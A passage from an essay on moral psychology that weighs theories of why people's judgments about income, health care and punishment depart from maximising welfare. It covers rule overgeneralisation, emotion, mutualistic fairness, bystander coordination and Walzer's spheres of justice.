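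In those dilemmas, people with psychopathic traits tended to choose the supposedly utilitarian answer, which was puzzling because utilitarianism requires equal concern for everyone. Kahane and colleagues explain that the dilemmas measure only willingness to harm (instrumental harm) and reveal little about equal concern (impartial beneficence). Equal concern would require people to give far more than most do. The median person in the UK gave £168 a year to charity, for example, while a tenth of the median salary would have been £2,700.

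In the general population, attitudes to impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent. People with more empathic concern, and those who identified more with all of humanity, scored higher on impartial beneficence but lower on instrumental harm. People with stronger psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm, and more religious people scored higher on impartial beneficence. Among moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes were closely associated. Philosophers may see that a single theory implies both, or may have chosen the theory because they already held both.

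The scale is therefore evidence against the idea that a single trait makes ordinary people more or less utilitarian. It is less informative about the eight cases, because it does not measure concern for equality or desert. A person could accept harm for the greater good and care equally about everyone, yet still take half of a lottery winner's $6. Most of the cases also do not test impartial beneficence, since respondents usually divided benefits between strangers and gave up nothing themselves.

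Asking people directly whether they accept utilitarianism would not solve the problem. Kahane and colleagues point out that people often do not know which principles guide their judgments, and that those who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not tend to reject opposing ones.

### What a correlation would prove

If people who are more averse to income inequality are also more averse to health inequality, researchers could predict one attitude from the other, but they would not know whether both came from the same idea of fairness. People who dislike risk might choose the safer distribution for both income and health. Others might always pick the option with the smallest gap, or misunderstand both questions in the same way.

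On Costa-Font and Cowell's agreement questions, people who thought success depended on luck were more averse to inequality in both income and health than people who thought it depended on effort. The difference was roughly a quarter of the scale for income and a fifth for health. This fits the idea that both judgments reflect a concern about whether people deserve what they have. But people who disliked taking risks were also more averse to both kinds of inequality, so at least two different attitudes could explain why answers about income and health are correlated.

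A weak correlation would also be hard to interpret, because noisy measurements make related attitudes look unrelated. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If it is 0.5 for the income questions and 0.4 for the health questions, even a perfect correlation will appear as only 0.45.

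A common principle could also exist without any correlation. A correlation depends on differences between people, so if everyone cared about desert to the same degree, the remaining differences would come from other sources. The same principle can also lead a person to different answers in different domains if their beliefs about those domains differ. Someone who holds people more responsible for smoking than for their incomes, as Robson and colleagues' participants typically did, could penalise smokers and still help the poor.

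Even within health, people's choices when their own health is at stake only partly explain how they judge inequality between others. In a study by Robson, Doran and colleagues (2025), *Do social preferences explain health inequality aversion?*, 903 people in the UK divided resources between hypothetical individuals and also chose between their own health and someone else's. Those who were more compassionate when they were the healthier person tended to be more averse to inequality between others, but these preferences explained only part of the variation in that aversion.

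No study published by late 2026 appears to have tested income, health care and criminal punishment together in the same people. Skitka and Tetlock came closest, but they studied punishment as a reason to withhold help, not as a sentence for a crime. A better test would give each person the same form of choice in all three domains, with the utilitarian option always raising well-being by the same proportion. Researchers could then vary past conduct, equality and harm separately and see whether the same change affects a person's judgments in each domain.

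## Explanations of a common structure

Until researchers test the same people in all three domains, they can judge explanations only by their fit with separate experiments. The table gives the predictions of five theories. According to the first four, judgments about income, health care and punishment have a single source, and according to the one in the last row, they do not.

| Why people depart from maximising welfare | Income | Health care | Punishment |
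|---|---|---|---|
| They overgeneralise useful rules | They share equally or reward work even when this does no good | They treat everyone alike even when this saves fewer lives | They match the penalty to the wrong even when this prevents no crime |
| Emotions drive their judgments | They resent undeserved gains | They feel alarm at abandoning a patient | They feel anger at the offender |
| They share the gains of cooperation fairly | They pay people for what they contribute | They help as members of a mutual insurance scheme would | They cancel the offender's unfair advantage |
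| They condemn what bystanders can agree to condemn | They object when someone visibly takes another's earnings | They object when someone visibly takes treatment away | They punish the visible act and ignore hidden odds |
| Each good has its own principle | Contribution or free exchange | Need | Desert |

### Useful rules in the wrong place

Baron traces many departures to the way people learn moral rules. A parent who sees a boy twisting his little brother's arm tells him not to hurt people. This rule is more useful than "don't twist your brother's arm", but the parent makes it up on the spot and doesn't explain when it stops applying. Baron compares the boy with pupils who learn that the area of a parallelogram is base times height, then use the formula on other shapes. A pupil who knows why it works (moving a triangle from one end to the other makes a rectangle) can see that it will fail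 for a trapezium.

Misuse of a moral rule is harder to correct than a pupil's mistake, which a teacher soon puts right, because people become committed to moral rules and because following a rule usually serves its purpose. For instance, sentences based on deterrence are usually similar to those based on desert, so people have little occasion to notice the difference. Even "an eye for an eye" began as a reform that limited feuds. But Baron thinks a court probably does harm if it applies this rule to a vaccine maker that was not negligent but whose vaccine killed a child.

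If he is right, we would expect people to follow a rule even when it cannot serve its purpose. In an experiment Baron describes, participants did so. They wanted a third party to pay more compensation to someone who went blind because a restaurant broke hygiene rules than to someone who went blind from a mosquito bite, although neither victim knew the cause. The person who caused an injury usually pays for it, so higher compensation also punishes them. Participants seem to have kept the habit of awarding more for injuries that someone caused, even when somebody else was paying.

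If this explanation is right, people should also drop a rule once they understand its purpose. The evidence for this is mixed. Many of the college students in Baron and Ritov's research on penalties said they had never heard that deterrence could justify punishment. Some accepted the argument when they heard it and others rejected it, and students who already knew it were similarly divided. Most of the Chicago law students refused to let the chance of detection affect penalties, even though they had studied deterrence. Ignorance of a rule's purpose therefore explains only some of the departures.

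Sunstein has applied the same idea to law and policy. His clearest example comes from an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying, while drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, which nearly doubled their risk. Sunstein thinks they were following a rule against rewarding betrayal that makes sense for babysitters and security guards but not for airbags.

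Koehler and Gershoff thought the choice might be reasonable, because an airbag that kills its owner also damages trust in manufacturers and safety agencies. Sunstein answered that this damage occurs only because people feel betrayed by airbags, so it cannot justify the feeling. Sunstein's argument is stronger, but the example is unusually easy because the drivers were choosing for themselves and presumably wanted to live. When people divide benefits among strangers or sentence offenders, they may not agree that welfare is the goal.

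### Mistaken by what standard?

Saying that someone overgeneralises a rule assumes that one knows the rule's purpose. Retributivists think the purpose of punishment is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, so in their view a punishment that deters nobody can still serve its purpose. Sunstein accepts that opponents of utilitarianism could make the same argument against it, by calling "maximise welfare" a rule of thumb that usually gives the right answer but fails when it conflicts with justice.

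Baron defends his standard without relying on intuitions about cases. He asks which norms we have reason to want other people to follow. Since the norms we already hold are in dispute, we can appeal only to our goals and our concern for other people's goals. A girl who wants to live and has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease has reason to want others to give her a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000, and no reason to want them to care whether her death would come from an act or an omission. He concludes more generally that we should want people to choose whatever has the best consequences for everyone's goals.

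A retributivist will object to setting existing norms aside. If desert is a reason to punish, this step excludes it before the reasons are weighed. Baron could reply that anyone could protect any prejudice in this way. That reply shows that desert needs a defence, but leaves open whether it has one.

The standard in this argument is also weaker than utilitarianism. It requires people to choose the outcome they judge best overall, and that judgment can take account of how benefits are distributed. Someone who thinks a society is better when everyone has the same cancer test can therefore choose that test without violating the standard. People violate it when they vote against reforms they consider beneficial. Many of the students who imagined running an island probably violated it too, since no ranking of the outcomes fits their refusals. Baron's argument is much stronger against the do-no-harm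 rule than against a preference for equality.

Sunstein tried to avoid the dispute by assuming only that the consequences of laws matter, other things being equal. Matthew Adler, a law professor, pointed out that this could mean either that consequences count for something or that they should often outweigh other considerations. On the first reading, a juror who ignores the chance of detection may have decided that desert outweighs deterrence. To show that she is mistaken, Sunstein needs the second reading, which many of his opponents reject. Adler saw no harm in defending it openly, since a controversial theory can still be true.

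The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann suggested judging people by their own standards instead. They described a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which managers decided how to treat an employee who had failed to post a package on time. Both liberal and conservative managers were harsher when the delay had serious results. When asked what they would have done if the results had been mild, the liberals reduced the punishment because they thought luck should not matter, so their harsher judgment was a mistake by their own standards. The conservatives thought results should count and did not change their minds, so by their standards the same judgment was not a mistake.

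On this test, some departures in the eight cases are probably errors. Few people would defend changing their view of prizes for students because a survey described the same prizes as the last round of a game. Other departures are not errors, at least for the people who make them. The psychologist Ilana Ritov, who has worked with Baron for decades, distinguishes quick habits of thought from rules that people adopt deliberately. She puts refusing to adjust damages for the chance of detection in the second group, because experts also refused after thinking about it.

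People may also ignore consequences because they think someone else should deal with them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made this point about juries. Courts ask jurors to decide what a particular defendant did and deserves, and withhold facts such as whether the defendant has insurance. Legislatures and agencies, which can investigate the effects of a policy, are better placed to deal with deterrence. The Phoenix jurors who ignored the detection rate may therefore have understood their job correctly. Anderson's argument does not explain why the Chicago students objected when a tax agency, the kind of body she had in mind, wanted to base penalties on the chance of detection.

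### Anger first, reasons later

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who also worked with Baron, gives emotion a larger role. He thinks emotional responses usually produce deontological judgments, which rest on duties and rights instead of total consequences. In his view, people then look for principles to justify these judgments. In a passage that Sheskin and Baumard quote, he calls deontological philosophy "to a large extent an exercise in moral rationalization". He thinks utilitarian judgments are more likely to come from genuine reasoning.

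Punishment fits this theory well. Angry people retaliate without working out whether this will deter anyone, but their retaliation still deters others, who learn not to provoke them. Evolution could have produced a desire for retribution that prevents wrongdoing even when the people who feel it are not thinking about prevention. Philosophers who feel this desire might then conclude that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. In Aharoni and Fridlund's small experiment, people continued to recommend punishment after an interviewer had ruled out every benefit they mentioned, as Greene would expect.

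In health care, the theory explains why a boy like Coby Howard moves people more than a larger number of unnamed patients. It could also explain the reluctance to disconnect someone from oxygen. In a 2001 brain-scanning study, Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered pushing a man in front of a trolley than when they considered diverting it with a switch. For income, Greene would presumably point to resentment of people who have money they did not earn.

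But many people depart from maximising welfare in choices unlikely to stir much emotion, such as those about milligrams of vitamin F. The spectators who gave up $2 to equalise two strangers' pay were reading a short description on a screen, and NICE estimates how much health will be lost through its severity weights before it approves a drug. Rehren and Zisman also found no sign that asking people to think carefully made them less interested in retribution, though their test was weak.

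Greene could reply that emotions do not have to be strong. He has distinguished feelings that work like an alarm, which forbid an act, from feelings that work like a currency, which people weigh against other things. Mild sympathy for the worse-off worker could be a currency. That would also explain why judgments about income and health so often end in compromise, such as a guaranteed minimum income or a higher weight for severe illness, while the choice of whether to push a man off a bridge allows no compromise.

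Utilitarians also need mild "currency" emotions, since somebody who felt nothing for the five people on the track would have no motive to save them. If these emotions lie behind both utilitarian and non-utilitarian judgments, they cannot explain why the two differ. In their work on distributions of well-being, Greene and Baron did not rely on emotion. They suggested that participants had made a mistake in reasoning by applying a rule about money to numbers that measured something else. Greene's theory is therefore more convincing for punishment and harm to a visible patient than for sharing money or screening populations.

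### Choosing and being chosen

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, propose that people apply one sense of fairness to income, help and punishment. They call their approach mutualistic because it starts from cooperation that benefits everyone who takes part. On this view, people judge as if everyone had agreed on how to share the burdens and benefits. The theory has to explain why people behave this way when no such agreement was made.

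The explanation relies on partner choice. Many earlier models of cooperation assumed that two individuals were stuck with each other and could only punish cheating by cheating back. In these models, very unfair bargains can last because a bad share is still better than nothing. Baumard and colleagues instead assume that people can leave. They cite field studies of hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza of Tanzania, who often settle a dispute by moving to another camp.

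Suppose one hunter puts three units of effort into a hunt and another puts in one. If the first gets less than three times as much meat as the second, he would do better to take the second hunter's role in three different hunts. Bargains therefore last only when each person's return is in proportion to what he puts in. A talented hunter also gets more, because any group he joins will do well and he can always find another group. People who demand more than their share on these terms lose their partners, while people who accept less let others exploit them.

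An egoist could follow these terms only when watched, but other people prefer partners who would be fair in any case, and they are good at detecting the difference. In an experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. They disapproved most when the administrator hesitated and then chose the money. Baumard and colleagues conclude that the most efficient way to look fair over a lifetime is to be fair. Natural selection would then favour people who value fairness for its own sake, even when they are anonymous.

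This gives a direct reason to expect moral judgment to depart from utilitarianism. A committed utilitarian would sacrifice his own interests for greater total welfare, but he would also sacrifice his partners' interests. Baumard and colleagues point out that few people look for a partner who would do that.

The theory fits judgments about earnings best. Baumard and colleagues describe an experiment by Norman Frohlich and colleagues in which pairs of people earned a dollar for each spelling mistake they corrected, and one member of each pair then divided the money. The most common choice, made by 30 of 73 people, was to leave the other person exactly what that person had earned. Of the 35 who had corrected fewer mistakes than their partner, eight gave away more than half the money, which nobody who cared only about their own income and equality would do.

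For health care, Baumard and colleagues use the model of mutual insurance. They mention a company that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, in which all members paid and only those whose houses burned down received anything. Everyone can gain from such a scheme on average, so people who cooperate this way will help the sick without tracking who has given or received what. They might also resent members who take avoidable risks, which would explain the penalty for smokers.

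A crime gives the offender an advantage at the victim's expense, and a penalty in proportion to the wrong restores the balance. The chance of detection doesn't affect that balance, and neither does the offender's knowledge of the penalty, which would explain why players in Zurich paid for punishment that the trustee could never discover. Partner choice alone does not predict such punishment, because someone who leaves a cheat for a better partner gains nothing by hurting the cheat first. Baumard and colleagues must also assume that a sense of fairness, once it has evolved, makes people want to correct unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off.

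### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

A later version of the theory, by André, Baumard and colleagues, gives it a mathematical form. They propose that moral judgment maximises a generalised Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used a simpler version to analyse bargaining. For two people it is:

(gain to person 1)^*w*₁ × (gain to person 2)^*w*₂

Each gain is what a person gets minus a baseline, such as what she would have without the agreement. The weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, can reflect how much each person contributed. A utilitarian adds the payoffs instead. In the example below, the baseline is zero and the weights are equal.

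| Payoffs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 |

The utilitarian chooses 10 and 2, while someone who maximises the product chooses 5 and 5. Unequal payoffs can still have the higher product, as 10 and 2 do compared with 4 and 4. If the first person contributed twice as much and therefore has a weight of 2, the product is 10² × 2 = 200 for the unequal payoffs and 5² × 5 = 125 for the equal ones, so 10 and 2 now ranks above 5 and 5. When two people can divide a fixed sum in any way, the product is highest if their shares are in proportion to their weights. With weights of 2 and 1, they would divide $6 into $4 and $2.

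The sum and the product disagree in this way only if the payoffs measure well-being. If the payoffs are in dollars, a utilitarian may also choose 5 and 5 because of declining marginal utility. The grapefruit example has the same problem.

The baseline can explain the do-no-harm rule. People do not voluntarily join an agreement that makes them worse off, so an offer to the imaginary island fails if either group of farmers would lose income. The baseline also depends on the starting point, which is why students could reject a change that ended equality and also reject one that restored it.

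The product may also explain why support for the universal cancer test fell so sharply. Someone who never gets a test gains nothing, and a single zero makes the whole product zero, so the test for everyone beats a test for half. When the tests reach 90% and 40% of people, both products are zero, and respondents must choose on other grounds, such as lives saved. But taken literally, the product also makes a test for 99% of people no better than no test at all. A defender of the product can avoid that result by counting each person's chances before anyone knows who will be tested, but then the product favours a lottery for the better test, which most people seem to reject.

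The theory predicts choices less well when lottery winnings are costly to redistribute. The American and Norwegian spectators had four options: $6 and $0, $4 and $1, $2 and $2, or $0 and $3. The products of the two payments are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so with equal weights, spectators should have been indifferent between the $4 and $1 split and the equal one. Most in both countries chose the equal split. Adding the $2 that each worker received for taking part makes the prediction worse, because the unequal split becomes $6 and $3, with a product of 18, while the equal split becomes $4 each, with a product of only 16.

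With equal weights, the product implies an aversion to inequality of *α* = 1 for well-being measured from the baseline. Survey estimates fall both above and below this value. Layard and Oparina estimated 0.48 for life satisfaction, and Robson and colleagues estimated 1.45 for healthy years. Estimates vary so much with the method that neither number refutes the theory, but they do not support this particular formula either.

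### Different views, needs and luck

Baumard and colleagues argue that people with the same sense of fairness can still disagree widely about who should get what, because their beliefs and circumstances differ. Europeans tend to think that poor people are trapped in poverty, while Americans tend to think they could escape by working harder, so the same principle leads them to favour different policies. Daily life can also affect people's views about who owns what. On the Indonesian island of Lamalera, where crews hunt whales together and divide the catch by set rules, people asked to propose a split of some money offered 58% of it on average. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who grow their food in individual gardens, offered much less.

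This reply works better for disagreements between societies than for those within them. Norwegian and American spectators knew the same facts about the workers, but Norwegians were more than twice as likely to equalise pay when one worker had done better. The two groups could still have had different beliefs about why that worker did better. Andre's spectators had less scope to differ in their beliefs, since they knew how the pay rates had affected effort, and they still disagreed about whether to correct for that effect. Unless researchers measure people's beliefs first, supporters of the theory can explain any disagreement by assuming a suitable difference in belief.

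Need is a problem for the idea of insurance. People can agree in advance to share a risk that might strike any of them, but nobody insures against a loss that has already happened. A partner who has been ill from birth is known to need a lot of help, so people who choose partners for their own advantage would be expected to avoid him. Yet Bauer and Romann's respondents gave extra firewood to a villager whose disease was present from birth. A defender of the insurance idea could imagine a contract that people made before birth, without knowing how healthy they would be. But that would be closer to Rawls's theory than to the situation of hunter-gatherers, who can see how healthy potential partners are.

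Luck raises a similar difficulty. Baumard and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues in which people typed text for money. Almost 80% of participants thought it fair to reward people for working longer, and almost 70% thought it fair to reward faster typists, though people may not control how fast they type. Partner choice explains this, since a fast typist is a useful partner. But almost 80% thought it unfair to reward people for a higher rate of pay per word, which the experimenters had assigned at random. It is less clear how partner choice explains this judgment, since a partner with a high rate also produces more money.

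Typing speed helps predict how useful someone will be next week, whereas a random pay rate that lasts for one session does not. That is a reasonable answer for this experiment, but it implies that people would accept lasting luck, such as inherited land or a rich country's wages, and many do not. Baumard and colleagues add that people have no right to the proceeds of an unfair advantage, and compare such advantages to stolen goods. But a random pay rate is not theft, and if people consider it unfair for some other reason, partner choice has not explained that reason.

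The theory also covers only part of morality. In a reply to commentators, Sperber (2013) discusses how far it extends to norms other than fairness that people commonly call moral. This limit matters less for income, health care and punishment than for, say, sexual purity, but people who rescue a patient in danger may be acting from compassion rather than a sense of fair shares.

### Agreeing on whom to blame

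The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban think that moral judgment evolved to help bystanders take sides. If bystanders to a quarrel backed their friends, the group would split, and if they always backed the stronger party, they would create a tyrant. If they all join the same side, the dispute ends quickly and with little harm to those who take part. To choose the same side, they need a signal that all of them can see, such as whether John pushed the man. They could not use the push's effect on total well-being, because people can argue about that endlessly.

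Sheskin and Baumard explain that people would then have two reasons to attend to visible acts. They would condemn only what others were likely to condemn, and they would avoid acts for which a crowd might turn on them. A doctor who disconnects a patient is an easier target for condemnation than one who leaves five patients without oxygen, and a president who cuts farmers' incomes is more exposed than one who declines a trade deal. The theory also explains why people match sentences to the crime rather than to the odds of detection, since bystanders can see a burnt house but not how many arsonists escape.

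DeScioli and Kurzban's theory explains the role of motives less well. Bystanders cannot see why an embezzler stole, yet the Princeton students gave him a longer sentence if he gambled the money away than if he gave it to poor workers. The theory also explains why people need shared signals better than it explains which signals they use. A rule that always blamed the taller person would coordinate bystanders well. DeScioli and Kurzban can say that the content of moral rules comes from elsewhere, but then their theory does not explain the ideas of merit, need and equality that dominate judgments about income and health care.

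Sheskin and Baumard propose a case that would distinguish their theory from DeScioli and Kurzban's. A government refuses to pay ransoms, so some hostages die, but fewer people are taken hostage in future. Everyone has the same chance of being taken, so the policy is fair and to everyone's advantage. On at least one version of DeScioli and Kurzban's theory, people should still object, because once a particular hostage is identified, she can accuse the government of harming her.

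The change in cure rates for AIDS patients gave each patient a better chance, so a concern for mutual advantage should favour it. Nobody could ever identify those who lost out, so there was no identifiable victim to accuse anyone. Some participants still refused the change. DeScioli and Kurzban could reply that a decision to lower a cure rate is itself a visible act, but the simplest explanation of the refusals seems to be that people apply a rule against doing harm out of habit.

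### A principle for each good

The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that what a good means to a community determines how people should distribute it, so he would not expect to find a single principle. If a society understands medical care as a response to illness, the care should go to those who need it. Punishment expresses public blame, so it should go only to people who deserve it. People can acquire most commodities by free exchange. Injustice often arises when success in one sphere brings advantages in another, as when the rich get better medical care because they are rich.

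In *Local Justice* (1992), the social theorist Jon Elster reached a related conclusion by studying how organisations choose people for kidney transplants, college places, military service and redundancy. They combine waiting time, need, merit, lotteries and other criteria, and the mixture varies with the good, the country and the period. We could not infer how firms choose whom to dismiss from how hospitals allocate kidneys.

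On this view, people's departures from maximising welfare in all three domains need no common explanation. Almost any principle other than utilitarianism will sometimes recommend an option with lower total welfare, so three unrelated principles would produce three kinds of departure, just as one shared principle would. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents gave different answers when the same numbers described needs than when they described tastes, as Walzer would expect.

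But people apply considerations from one domain in another. They judge patients by desert when they penalise smokers, and they refuse to harm one group to benefit another, whether the harm is to income or to health. Walzer could reply that a community may understand health care as a reward for sensible living as well as a response to need. His theory would then fit any result and predict little. Researchers could make it testable by asking people what a good is for before asking how to share it. If Walzer is right, people who see a hospital bed as a response to need will ignore whether a patient smokes, while those who see it as something earned will penalise smokers.

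### Does explaining a judgment discredit it?

Critics of utilitarianism often rely on cases where it seems to give a terrible answer. In one by H. J. McCloskey, a sheriff could frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen other people. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks research like Sunstein's weakens this kind of argument. People's certainty that the sheriff shouldn't do this may come from a rule made for ordinary life. Hare distrusted intuitions about fantastic cases for the same reason. Baron thinks philosophers beg the question when they defend the distinction between acts and omissions by appealing to their own intuitions about it.

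In the best-known reply, Rawls held that we should test moral theories against our considered judgments and revise either until they agree, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Singer objects that a moral theory does not have to explain our judgments the way a scientific theory has to explain observations. People in formerly Christian societies, for example, may condemn suicide because of what their ancestors believed, and a moral theory can reject that judgment.

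But utilitarians also rely on intuition. They think that suffering is bad and that one person's suffering matters as much as another's, and Singer accepts that even this view must rest on a fundamental intuition. That intuition may also have evolved. If Baumard and colleagues are right, people became impartial because impartial people attracted partners for cooperation. An evolutionary origin would then discredit the belief in equal concern if it discredits the belief in desert, unless the two beliefs differ in some other way.

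Singer responds by separating our underlying values from intuitions that merely help us promote them. He would count well-being as an underlying value and desert as a useful rule, but a retributivist would count both as underlying values. Baron tries to settle this disagreement without appealing to intuition, by arguing about which norms we should want others to follow. His argument works only for people who agree to leave desert out of the reasons they start with.

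The kind of explanation therefore matters more than whether one exists. If people prefer a cancer test only because of the order in which they heard two questions, their preference gives nobody a reason to choose that test. An evolutionary explanation is less decisive. Baron notes that a warlike nation may conquer its neighbours and spread its chauvinism to them, but this doesn't show that chauvinism is right. Similarly, a sense of fairness that helped our ancestors find partners is neither correct nor wrong for that reason.

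Some defenders of Rawls's method say that people should also consider where their judgments come from. Singer does not object to this version, because it allows people to give up any intuition, however firm, for a good enough reason. He and these defenders still disagree about how much weight a judgment keeps when someone continues to hold it after learning its likely origin.

Baron recommends that psychologists criticise particular arguments as biased, rather than policies or the people who support them. Someone who defends the universal cancer test by saying that everyone should have an equal chance has made a mistake, since a lottery for the better test would also give everyone an equal chance. This objection doesn't apply to someone who defends the test because a health service should leave no member out, so a psychologist would need a different argument to change her mind.
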